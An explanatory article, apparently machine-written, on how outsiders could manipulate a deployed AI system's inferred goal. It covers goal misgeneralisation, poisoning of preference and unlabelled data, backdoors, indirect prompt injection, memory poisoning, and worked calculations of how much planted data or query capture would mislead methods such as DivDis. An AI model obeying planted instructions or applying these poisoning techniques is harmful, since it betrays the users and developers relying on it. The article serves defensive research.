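# Steering an agent's inferred goal by manipulating its deployment environment

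## How does a deployed system infer its goal, and where can an attacker reach it?

A machine-learning system acquires its goal mostly in training, when developers reward some outcomes and not others. Training rarely determines the goal completely, because several goals may fit everything the system encountered in training and diverge only later. After release, some systems choose among these goals using the inputs they process, the ratings people give, the behaviour they observe and the notes they keep about a user. This choice is called goal disambiguation. It often relies on preference inference, which means using a person's or group's choices, ratings, behaviour or statements to estimate what they want.

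A system's deployment stream is the input it receives once in use, and outsiders can usually add to it. Anyone can post to a public forum, a visitor can rearrange objects in a house, and a stranger may own a web page that an assistant reads. If the system infers its goal from this input, whoever supplies the input has some influence over the goal. Few researchers have measured that influence directly. Most of the relevant experiments concern related problems, such as corrupted training data, false ratings, and agents that obey text planted in a document.

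### Why training data can fit more than one goal

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward. An agent learns the game by reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those that lead to reward. Because the coin was always at the far right during training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level.

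Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that only moves or jumps right. Most of the coins were simply in the agent's path. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

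This failure is goal misgeneralisation, and it has a compact definition. Let R be the reward the developers intend, E the set of training environments and E′ a set of new ones. Write π for the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and π(R) for a policy that earns the highest expected reward under R. In the version that Armstrong and colleagues give, an agent misgeneralises its goal if there is some other reward function R′ such that

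- on E, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)
- on E′, π ≈ π(R′) but π ≉ π(R)

The agent behaves like a maximiser of R′ everywhere, but this matches what a maximiser of R would do only in training. In CoinRun, R rewards collecting the coin, while R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end of the level.

A low score in the new environments does not show that an agent has learned the wrong goal, since a broken agent also scores badly. The formal test of Langosco and colleagues therefore compares two explanations of the agent's path, that it pursues some reward and that it follows an arbitrary fixed policy, and requires the first to be more probable. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any learning system and adds that the system must still be capable of the intended task. This failure is also distinct from a faulty reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)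 separates goal misspecification, in which the stated goal is a poor proxy for the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the underlying problem most generally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. If the objectives diverge badly outside those distributions, and the training method does not favor some optimal agents over others, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective. In their example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model may learn to predict correctness or to predict what the engineer would say, and both fit the labels equally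 well. The difference appears only when the model meets code too subtle for the engineer to judge correctly.

Training can leave the goal ambiguous even when some levels distinguish the proxy goal from the true one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training in which a small fraction α of levels do this, meaning that pursuing the proxy there can lower the score by more than some amount C. Scores are scaled from 0 to 1, and real training stops slightly short of the best possible score, by an amount ε. They prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy passes training but fully pursues the proxy in deployment. In practice, though, a few distinguishing levels can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it.

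To prevent this failure, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also propose training the agent against an adversary that keeps selecting levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In theory this rules the failure out, but it assumes that developers can generate levels where the possible goals call for different behaviour, and can reward the right behaviour in them. Where they can't, something other than the reward must determine which goal the agent learns.

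When several goals fit the training data equally well, the network's architecture and training history determine by default which one the agent pursues, and no one can yet predict the result across settings. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 counted trials, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Developers who dislike such arbitrary defaults have good reason to let a system keep learning about its goal after release.

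### What a system can learn from in use

A standard CoinRun agent's goal is fixed when training ends, so the agent does not infer it during deployment. Moving the coin can change what the agent collects, but not its goal. An attacker can change a deployed agent's goal only where that goal depends on information received after training.

Unlabelled data is the least obvious source of information about the intended goal. In levels where the coin has been moved, the images alone are enough to show that "get the coin" and "go right" now lead to different actions, though no reward shows which one the developers meant. The DivDis and ACE algorithms use unlabelled inputs to build rival rules, and a person can then pick the right one with very little effort. An attacker might tamper with the pool of inputs or with the person's choice.

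Comparisons and ratings are more direct. A person sees two behaviours and picks the better one, or gives a thumbs-up. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that many other signals can also be read as choices. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths a person could have shown. Pushing a robot's arm aside is a choice among possible pushes, and switching the robot off is a choice against leaving it on. Even the state of a room counts, because shoes lined up by the door are evidence that somebody wanted them there.

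A system can learn a lot from such a broad range of behaviour, but an attacker can easily tamper with the evidence, since the system can see how shoes are arranged without knowing who arranged them. Methods that infer a reward from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, usually assume that the observed person acts almost optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption to allow for people who are still learning the task. Someone who is pretending differs from a learner because their mistakes need not fade with practice.

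An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to demonstrating such an attack. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and in training it could learn the order by following an expert. At test time they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order. The agent kept following it and incurring penalties, although it could observe them. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a misgeneralised goal of imitating the partner. The agent's behaviour supports that explanation, because a system weighing evidence about the order should have changed course after the penalties. The experiment therefore shows that a bad guide can misdirect an agent, but it supports only by analogy the claim that false evidence can change what an agent infers.

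Language models can also infer goals from written statements, including stored ones. An assistant with persistent memory reuses its notes about a user across conversations, so one sentence about the user's tastes can shape many later tasks. Models also infer tasks from the text in their context. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked the user for the value of 6. The examples were consistent with both "ask for what is missing" and "ask something before answering".

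### Three planted observations

A small calculation shows how an attacker can use such evidence against the learner. Suppose a household robot clears the hall table, and its training is equally consistent with the goal of keeping the owner's letters and the goal of recycling them. The owner wants them kept.

Jeon and colleagues model a person as choosing option c with a probability proportional to exp(β·r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of that option to the person and β expresses how rational the person is. For two options this is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The robot then updates its belief about the reward by Bayes' rule:

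P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

After the robot sees a choice, its belief in a candidate reward is proportional to its earlier belief multiplied by how probable the choice would be if that candidate were correct. Suppose that finding a letter in the recycling has probability 2/3 if the owner wants letters thrown out and 1/3 if the owner wants them kept. The owner wants them kept, but a visitor who wants the owner's post to disappear puts a letter in the recycling on three successive days. The odds on the wrong goal go from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1, so the robot ends up assigning probability 8/9 to its owner wanting letters thrown out.

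The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on two questionable assumptions, that the owner made each choice and that each choice is independent evidence. A more suspicious robot would start with a 50% probability that one visitor binned all the letters and would have done so whatever the owner wanted.

| Letters found in the recycling | Belief in the wrong goal, trusting robot | Belief in the wrong goal, suspicious robot |
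|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 80% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50.4% |

The longer an unbroken run of letters gets, the more the suspicious robot attributes it to the visitor, and the less it infers from it about the owner. This makes the robot slower to learn. If the owner really did want the letters gone, the robot would need some other kind of evidence to find out.

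Honest evidence can outweigh planted evidence, but because it is noisy, it needs more than a bare majority. Suppose the owner's handling of a letter points to the right goal two times in three and to the wrong goal otherwise. On average, each honest observation then moves the trusting robot's log-odds toward the right goal a third as far as a planted one moves them toward the wrong goal. If the visitor supplies a fraction a of the observations, the wrong goal wins in the long run when a > (1 − a)/3, that is, when a > 1/4.

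The inference also depends on β, how rational the robot assumes people are. A higher β makes each choice shift the robot's estimate of the goal more. If each observation favors a goal by 10 to 1, a single planted letter raises the probability of the wrong goal to 91%. In the limit of perfect rationality, which Jeon and colleagues treat as a set of hard constraints, one planted choice can eliminate the right goal.

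This kind of strategic evidence has worked against a real inference method. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) describes a robot that pools several people's demonstrations, infers a reward using a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, and acts on it. The paper's solver constructs demonstrations that give up some immediate reward in exchange for influence over what the robot does later. The manipulator is one of the people the robot serves, whereas the visitor with the letters is an outsider, but the inference goes wrong in the same way.

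### What the attacker controls

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines a threat model as a description of who the attacker is, what they want, how they gain access, and what the system trusts. Five properties matter most for attacks on an inferred goal.

One factor is the attacker share, the fraction of the relevant inputs, ratings or documents that the attacker controls. This share depends heavily on which inputs are relevant. A hundred fake ratings are a tiny fraction of a platform's millions, but an attacker who controls three letters may control all the evidence a robot has about one household's post.

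Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model and its training, from black-box attackers, who can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack against it. White-box results are best read as worst cases, though these are not always far from ordinary cases. Shahriar and colleagues find that most published attacks on language-model agents succeed without inside knowledge.

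An attacker who can give a system inputs may be unable to give it feedback. For example, someone who can post pictures that a model will process may have no way to label or rate them, a restriction that Vassilev and colleagues call a label limit. In the CoinRun case, such a person could influence which rival rules the system considers but could not answer the question that decides between them. Indirect access may be enough, however. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker cannot write to an agent's memory but sends it queries that lead it to store harmful records itself. When the agent later retrieved those records for a victim, the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average.

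Persistence includes both how long the attacker keeps going and how long the effect lasts. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) formalises the former for systems that learn a long series of tasks. An attack is frequent if the number of corrupted tasks grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number however long learning continues. An infrequent attack can still do lasting damage if the system retains what it learned early. Brown and Young saw something like this in their mazes, where features of the first goal still attracted the agent after a second stage of training that no longer rewarded them. Their experiment used toy mazes and involved no attacker, so it only suggests that the first evidence a system receives may be the most valuable to corrupt.

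Finally, attacks differ in their aim. A general attack tries to make the system worse in any way, while a targeted attack tries to produce one particular result. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies targeted attacks in which the attacker adds comparisons to a dataset, ideally as few as possible, until the learner's policy is within a set distance of a chosen one. When only two candidate goals remain, the two aims coincide, because getting the system to reject one goal leads it to adopt the other.

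### Kinds of attack

Poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from or uses to update itself. The visitor's letters are poisoning because they change what the robot believes and continue to affect it after the visitor has left. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage, which makes sense for a model that stops learning at release. But some models keep updating themselves on the unlabelled inputs they process, which is called test-time adaptation, and some agents write to their own memory. These systems can be poisoned after release. An attacker can also use an agent's surroundings to corrupt training data indirectly. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of the agent supply chain, considers a compromised web page that leads one agent to produce tainted demonstrations, which are then used to train another.

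A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so a model with one can pass every check that doesn't include the trigger. An attacker typically has to intervene twice, first in training to plant the behaviour and then in use to present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other class of attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data.

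In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that a language-model agent will read while doing its task, such as an email or a product page. The attack works without any change to the model because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The victim is often the agent's own user.

An ordinary adversarial example also leaves the model unchanged. The attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads it. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign may cause a car's vision system to mistake it for a speed limit sign, but the car's goal of obeying signs doesn't change.

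### Three outcomes

These categories describe what the attacker does, but not what goes wrong inside the system. Three different failures can each lead the household robot to put the same letter in the same bin.

**Misinferred goal.** The visitor throws letters away on three days, and the robot concludes that its owner wants letters thrown away. It pursues the wrong goal because the visitor manipulated its evidence of what the owner wants.

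In a **hijacked command**, an outsider's instruction takes precedence over the robot's evidence about what its owner wants. For example, the robot obeys an instruction to clear away all post, printed on a leaflet on the hall table, even though its evidence still indicates that the owner keeps letters.

**Perception error.** A pattern printed on an envelope makes the robot's camera classify the letter as packaging. The robot throws it away, although its goal is still to keep letters.

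Strictly speaking, an attack on goal disambiguation succeeds only when the system infers the wrong goal, and the usual terms do not separate this case from others. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a category called "Agent Goal Hijack". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it covers malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or its decision path, so it includes both the visitor's letters and the leaflet. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the stated aim, does not separate the cases either, since it would count each of the three letters as a success.

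A follow-up test can often distinguish a misinferred goal from a hijacked command or a perception error. The tester removes the leaflet and the patterned envelope, sends the visitor home, and puts an ordinary letter on the table. A robot that misinferred its goal will throw the letter out, whereas one that suffered either of the other failures should keep it. The result is harder to interpret if the robot saved the leaflet's instruction to memory as something its owner wants, because the hijacked command has then become a misinferred goal.

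## Can unlabelled data change which goal a system settles on?

Unlabelled data can affect which goal a system settles on, even though they show only what the system encounters in use and not what anyone wants from it. Some learning methods compare candidate rules on new unlabelled inputs to find where the rules disagree, then choose which inputs a person should judge. An attacker who adds inputs can interfere with both steps.

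The original experiments on these methods did not include an attacker, so most of the case for an attack is inference from how the methods respond to shifted data, although a real attack exists on a related kind of learning. Most of the experiments also use image classifiers, whose candidate rules are analogous to an agent's candidate goals. "Sort by animal" and "sort by background" can fit the same labels, just as "get the coin" and "go right" fit the same rewards in CoinRun.

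### Finding rival rules

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed a method called DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their running example, every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could look at the animal and another at the background, and both would label every photo correctly. More photos from the same source would not tell the two classifiers apart, but a photo of a cow in a desert would. DivDis looks for such photos among unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will be used.

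The method trains a single network with several output layers, called heads, which share everything but the last layer. There are two heads by default. Each one learns to reproduce the labels on the training photos, while a further term in the loss pushes the heads apart on the unlabelled pool. For two heads with predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, this term is their mutual information:

L_MI = D_KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) · p(ŷ₂) )

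D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is zero when the two heads' answers are independent. If Lee and colleagues had rewarded disagreement instead, a head could have relied on the background, as its partner does, and given the opposite answer on new photos. Mutual information is high when the heads always disagree as well as when they always agree, so the loss discourages both. An optional third term keeps each head's overall proportion of "cow" and "camel" answers near an expected value. Without it, a head could become independent of its partner by answering "cow" to every new photo.

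To choose a head, DivDis then ranks the unlabelled photos by how far apart the heads' predictions are. A person labels the photos with the most disagreement, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. The default is 16 labels, but one was enough on MNIST-CIFAR, a test set in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or a truck.

In one test, every waterbird in the training photos appeared over water and every landbird over land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, a good result for so little supervision. A model trained the ordinary way reached 7.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned to classify the photos by background.

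Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains whole models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way and usually picks up the simplest rule that fits. The second must fit the same labels but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. With two classes, the penalty on an input is

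A = −log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models disagree if each draws its answer independently. D-BAT therefore seeks disagreement on every unlabelled input, whereas DivDis seeks independence. This difference determines which data can mislead each method.

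### From rules to rewards in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent's goal, using their proprietary Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). They started with an agent that had always found the coin at the right-hand end during training. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly to the right and receiving no reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

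A person could then look at two pictures, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and pick the one that showed the intended goal. This choice supplies one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version did not ask for a choice and tried to maximise the average of the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues compared both versions with the standard agent and a simple policy of always going right.

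| Agent | Human feedback in the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | None | 65.42% |
| ACE | One choice between two pictures | 71.70% |

ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, but it clearly pursued it, turning back for coins that the standard agent ran past. Prudent ACE improved on the standard agent by 6.29 percentage points without any feedback, so the unlabelled images helped even before a person chose between the candidates.

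Of these methods, ACE comes closest to goal disambiguation in the strict sense. Its candidate goals came from inputs it received after training, and an answer given after training selected one. Given a wrong answer, ACE would presumably have trained the agent to run to the wall, but Armstrong and colleagues did not test this.

### Later work

Researchers have since tried to find rival rules with less computation and looser requirements. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* that training many models to disagree on a supplied set of unfamiliar inputs takes a lot of computation. *DIVERSE* (2026) avoids retraining by adding small adjustable layers to a trained network and searching their settings for versions that are equally accurate but behave differently. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*,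 a direct sequel to the CoinRun work, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) look for candidate rules that fit the training data but differ on only some of the new inputs. This is more realistic than D-BAT's requirement, because rival rules usually agree on many ordinary cases.

Another approach uses the labelled data instead. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, disturbs each training input slightly and checks whether a fully trained model changes its prediction. Predictions flip far more often on examples that break the unintended rule, because the model had to fit those individually. Giving these examples more weight raised accuracy on the worst group of bird photos from 57.3% to 80.8%. An attacker who can only add unlabelled inputs cannot interfere with this procedure. But it works only if the training set contains exceptions to the unintended rule, and there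 are none when both the intended and unintended rules fit every label.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) concludes that neither scale nor self-supervised training, in which a model learns without human labels, inherently removes reliance on accidental cues. An ambiguity can also go unnoticed when a language model resolves it consistently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models incomplete task descriptions and sampled several programs for each. On a large fraction of the tasks, all the programs followed the same interpretation. A system that asks its user for clarification only when its own answers differ would not have asked about those tasks.

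### The mix of unlabelled data

DivDis and D-BAT depend on how often the rival rules agree in the unlabelled pool. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, call this fraction the spurious ratio. If h* is the intended rule and h an unintended one, the ratio on a set of data D is

r = P( h*(x) = h(x) ), for x drawn from D

At a ratio of 1, the rules agree on every input. At 0, they always give opposite answers. At 0.5, if the two classes are equally common, knowing one rule's answer doesn't help predict the other's.

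Benoit and colleagues prove results for a toy problem with points on a square. The intended rule separates left from right, the unintended rule separates top from bottom, and the labelled points come only from the two quarters where these rules agree. The first model learns the unintended rule. The proof covers the second model for ratios from 0 to 0.5, using a version of DivDis that trains its heads one at a time. DivDis finds the intended rule exactly at 0.5, but at 0 it finds a diagonal boundary halfway between the two rules. D-BAT finds the intended rule at 0, but at 0.5 it learns the exact reverse of the unintended rule, which contradicts even the labelled data.

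Experiments on images showed the same pattern. On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the ratio moved away from each method's best value, and it approached chance as the ratio approached 1. Adjusting the strength of the disagreement term and the number of heads did not restore the lost accuracy. Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always choose the best available head, so the drop reflects a failure to produce a good head, which no later feedback could fix.

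The effect was smaller on a more realistic task, judging hair colour in photos of celebrities when gender had perfectly predicted it in training.

| Average accuracy by spurious ratio of the unlabelled photos | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis, heads trained in sequence | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

DivDis loses only 1.3 points when the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0, but 12.9 points when it rises to 1. The 30-point drop is best read as showing what can happen on a task designed to make the rival cues clean and separate.

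Benoit and colleagues chose these mixtures to study the methods, not to attack them, but one of their experiments resembles a targeted attack. It used two networks, a simple multilayer perceptron and an image network called ResNet18. The training data fitted both the intended rule and the unintended rule that each network learns most readily. They then ran D-BAT with two different unlabelled pools. With one pool, the perceptron reached 89.2% and ResNet18 56.7%. With the other, the perceptron fell to 55.4% and ResNet18 rose to 77.0%.

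Because the training labels were the same throughout, someone who knows which network a developer uses might be able to choose an unlabelled pool that determines whether the network learns the intended rule. A real attacker would have slightly less power than in the experiment, where the test images came from the same distribution as each pool. The attacker could change the pool but would not usually control the cases on which the system's performance matters.

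### How much could planted data shift the ratio?

What follows is a derivation, not an experiment. Suppose that the natural data have spurious ratio r, and that an attacker supplies a share a of the pool, with ratio s among the planted points. The ratio of the mixture is

r′ = (1 − a)r + as

If r = 0.5, s = 1 and a = 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. In the animal example, the attacker would add photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. Each photo looks normal, so checking them individually would not reveal the attack.

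When the ratio is near 1, both rules give the same answer on almost every photo, which hides the ambiguity. At exactly 1, comparing their answers on the pool cannot separate them. DivDis can have trouble at ratios below 1, because its loss starts to penalise the pair of heads it is supposed to find. If each rule divides the pool evenly between the classes, the mutual information between the rules, which the loss penalises, is 1 − H(r′) bits, where r′ is the ratio and H is the binary entropy function. It is 0 at a ratio of 0.5, about 0.03 at 0.6, 0.53 at 0.9 and 1 at 1.

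An attacker who controls a fifth of the pool therefore does little damage this way. To raise the ratio from 0.5 to 0.9, the attacker would have to supply 80% of the pool, or four planted photos for each natural one. Planting also only dilutes the photos that distinguish the rules. If 500 of 1,000 natural photos do so, all 500 remain after the attacker adds 250 uninformative ones. The attack is more plausible against a small data stream, such as what a robot sees in a single household, or where the attacker can also keep natural examples out.

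The attacker can also lower the ratio by adding cows on sand and camels on grass. This can make DivDis less accurate even though it makes the ambiguity more visible, because DivDis is designed for rules that are independent rather than opposed. With s = 0 and the same 20% share, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In the toy square, Benoit and colleagues' formula puts the second head's boundary at an angle of arctan((1 − 2r′)/(1 − r′)) from the true one, or about 18 degrees, which is enough to mislabel one-twelfth of the square.

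D-BAT is vulnerable to planted points on which the rules agree. Its penalty becomes infinite when two fully confident models agree on an input, because the probability of disagreement is then zero. In the idealised proof, even a small region of such points forces the second model to reverse the unintended rule, regardless of the training labels. Real models are not fully confident, and Benoit and colleagues found that they shift gradually. A developer could also detect the extreme form of this failure, because the second model would start mispredicting the training labels.

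Training more heads does not guarantee protection. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for certain pool sizes n, there can be 2n − 1 rules that all fit the training data, agree with each other on at most half of the pool, and do no better than chance on the pool. They suggest estimating the pool's spurious ratio and combining the two kinds of loss accordingly. An attacker who can change the ratio might also be able to bias the estimate, unless the developer bases it on data that outsiders cannot access.

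### Who chooses the questions?

DivDis asks for labels on only a few points, so an attacker may do better by targeting those. This is also an inference. In Lee and colleagues' largest experiment, on images of tissue from a new hospital, the pool held 600,030 unlabelled images. If an attacker's 16 images caused more disagreement than any others, they would fill the whole query set while making up less than 0.003% of the pool.

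To do this, an attacker would need some knowledge of the heads or a good guess about which features they use. Some natural images may already provoke nearly the maximum disagreement, and the planted ones would then have to compete with them for places in the query set. An attacker who filled the query set could still fail. Suppose all 16 planted photos show cows in deserts and the labeller honestly answers "cow" each time. The animal head gets 16 right and the background head none, so the attacker has helped DivDis find the intended rule.

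To mislead a system whose labeller is honest, the attacker needs photos that the intended head gets wrong and the unintended head gets right. One might show a cow on grass, photographed from an odd angle or altered slightly so that the animal head classifies it as a camel. The honest label is "cow", which matches the background head's prediction. Honest labels therefore protect the system only if the intended head classifies the labelled photos correctly.

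With two classes and two confident heads, exactly one head is right on each disputed point, so each label counts as a vote for one head. If the intended head is right on every natural disputed point, the attacker needs 9 of the 16 places to win. If it is right on 90% of them, 8 places are enough on average. Each planted photo causes only a perception error in the intended head, but together the photos can make DivDis keep the wrong rule, which it will continue to use after they are gone.

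Choosing points at random would make the attacker's share of the pool matter again. Lee and colleagues give a bound for this case. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

independent random labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the two best heads. Suppose the intended head is right on 95% of natural photos and the unintended head on 50%. The bound then calls for 44 labels to choose correctly with 95% probability. If a tenth of the pool consists of the attacker's misleading photos, the gap narrows from 0.45 to 0.305 and the bound rises to 95 labels. Once the attacker supplies more than 31% of the pool, the wrong head is more accurate on it, and extra labels only make the mistake more certain.

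The bound does not cover the default method, which queries disputed points, because those points are not drawn independently at random. Random querying is safer against this attack but needs more labels. On MNIST-CIFAR, it needed about 32 labels to do what the default method did with one.

Lee and colleagues also describe having a person choose between heads using heat maps that show which parts of a training image each head relies on. On MNIST-CIFAR, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, which was enough to tell them apart. This method requires no labels from the pool, so an attacker cannot control which examples a person is asked to label, though planted data could still affect which heads DivDis produces.

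ACE has less margin for error because it relies on a single question. If the coin lay against the right-hand wall in both pictures, for example, a person could not tell which goal each picture represented. One advantage over asking someone to label photos is that the person knows the answer will set the goal and can refuse to choose between unclear pictures.

The same reasoning extends to active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses examples for a person to label. Lee and colleagues point out that their mutual-information term resembles a common criterion for choosing them. An active learner that takes candidates from the public could therefore use its limited labels on an attacker's examples. It would also train on those labels, whereas DivDis uses labels only to pick a head. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Benoit and colleagues test query capture, and its success against a trained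 network would depend on how easily an attacker can find points of the required kind.

### A real attack on unlabelled data

Semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, provides direct evidence that poisoning unlabelled data works. In the leading methods of around 2020, the model predicts a label for each unlabelled example and then trains on these predictions much as if they were human labels. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, exploited this process without changing any labels.

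The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image, such as labelling a certain dog as a bird. Carlini added a chain of images to the unlabelled data, starting at a labelled bird and blending in small steps into the dog. The model learns the bird from its label and assigns the same label to the next image, which looks almost identical. That guess becomes training data, which leads the model to label the following image the same way. If the attacker added only the dog, the model would probably label it correctly. In one run, the start of the chain had the desired label after about 10 passes through the data, and the target had it by pass 80.

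The attack needed very little data. In CIFAR-10, one of the image collections Carlini used, 0.1% of the data is about 50 of the 50,000 images. With that share poisoned, the attack succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts against FixMatch, the most accurate of the methods. Across three methods and three image collections, it succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. The poisoned models kept their normal accuracy on other images, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

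More accurate learning methods were more vulnerable, probably because they extract more from unlabelled data. In one comparison, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against newer methods but rarely against older, less accurate ones. Extra labels helped in some cases. Going from 40 labels to 4,000 cut the attack's success rate against a method called MixMatch from 5 in 8 to 1 in 8, but the rate against another method, FixMatch, stayed at 7 in 8. The samples were small because each attempt required training a model from scratch.

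In the main version of the attack, the attacker knows at least one labelled example. Without that knowledge, Carlini needed more planted data. When planted data made up 1% of the total, about half of the attempts produced the chosen label. The model still misclassified the target every time, but often as a class Carlini had not chosen.

Carlini also tested defences. Simple blends of two images lie on a straight line in pixel space, so a program can find them in minutes. Grouping similar images and removing the largest group also caught the attack, but an attacker can create a smoother chain with an image generator or vary the images so that they no longer count as similar under the defender's measure.

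A stronger defence tracks how the model's guesses change during training. The guess for an ordinary image is influenced by many other images, while the guesses along a planted chain follow one another closely. In Carlini's tests, this difference perfectly separated planted images from clean ones, but the defence required training the model twice. When an attack had failed, the defence still found all the planted images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. Carlini expected future attacks to defeat it, and an attacker who knew about the defence could try to make the chain's influence look less concentrated.

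On its own, this attack makes a model misread a chosen image, which is a perception error rather than a misinferred goal. DivDis and D-BAT do not train on guessed labels, so the chain would not carry over to them directly. The experiment still shows that unlabelled points can move a network from one rule that fits its labels to another, and that an attacker who controls a tiny share of the unlabelled data can cause this when the points support each other.

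### Settling the goal before release

Developers can prevent this by resolving the ambiguity during training, where outsiders have less access. The adversarial training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose does this by minimising worst-case regret, the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score. In their example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. If the mouse learns to run to the corner, the adversary keeps moving the cheese elsewhere until the mouse scores poorly by ignoring it.

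Their guarantee is unusually relevant when an attacker controls the environment. If the agent can see the whole level and training comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, its expected score is within ε of the best possible under any distribution over the levels considered, including one an attacker picks. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the training adversary falls short of finding the worst levels. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, it may also have some regret that no training can remove.

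In experiments, existing versions of this training produced goal misgeneralisation less often than standard training, but did not always prevent it. An agent trained this way does not revise its goal in response to unlabelled inputs, so an attacker gains nothing by planting them, but the agent also cannot use them to discover an ambiguity that its developers missed.

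## Can one user's inputs change how an adapting model treats everyone else's?

Carlini's chain of images corrupted an unlabelled data set during training. Test-time adaptation lets attackers do something similar to a deployed model, because the model updates itself on users' inputs. When many users share one model, an attacker can change how it treats another person's input without touching that input. Experiments on image classifiers have repeatedly produced this effect, though its size depends on what the attacker knows and how the model adapts. Some language models also adapt on unlabelled prompts, and an attacker's inputs can influence which behaviour earns a reward in these models.

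### How a model adapts without labels

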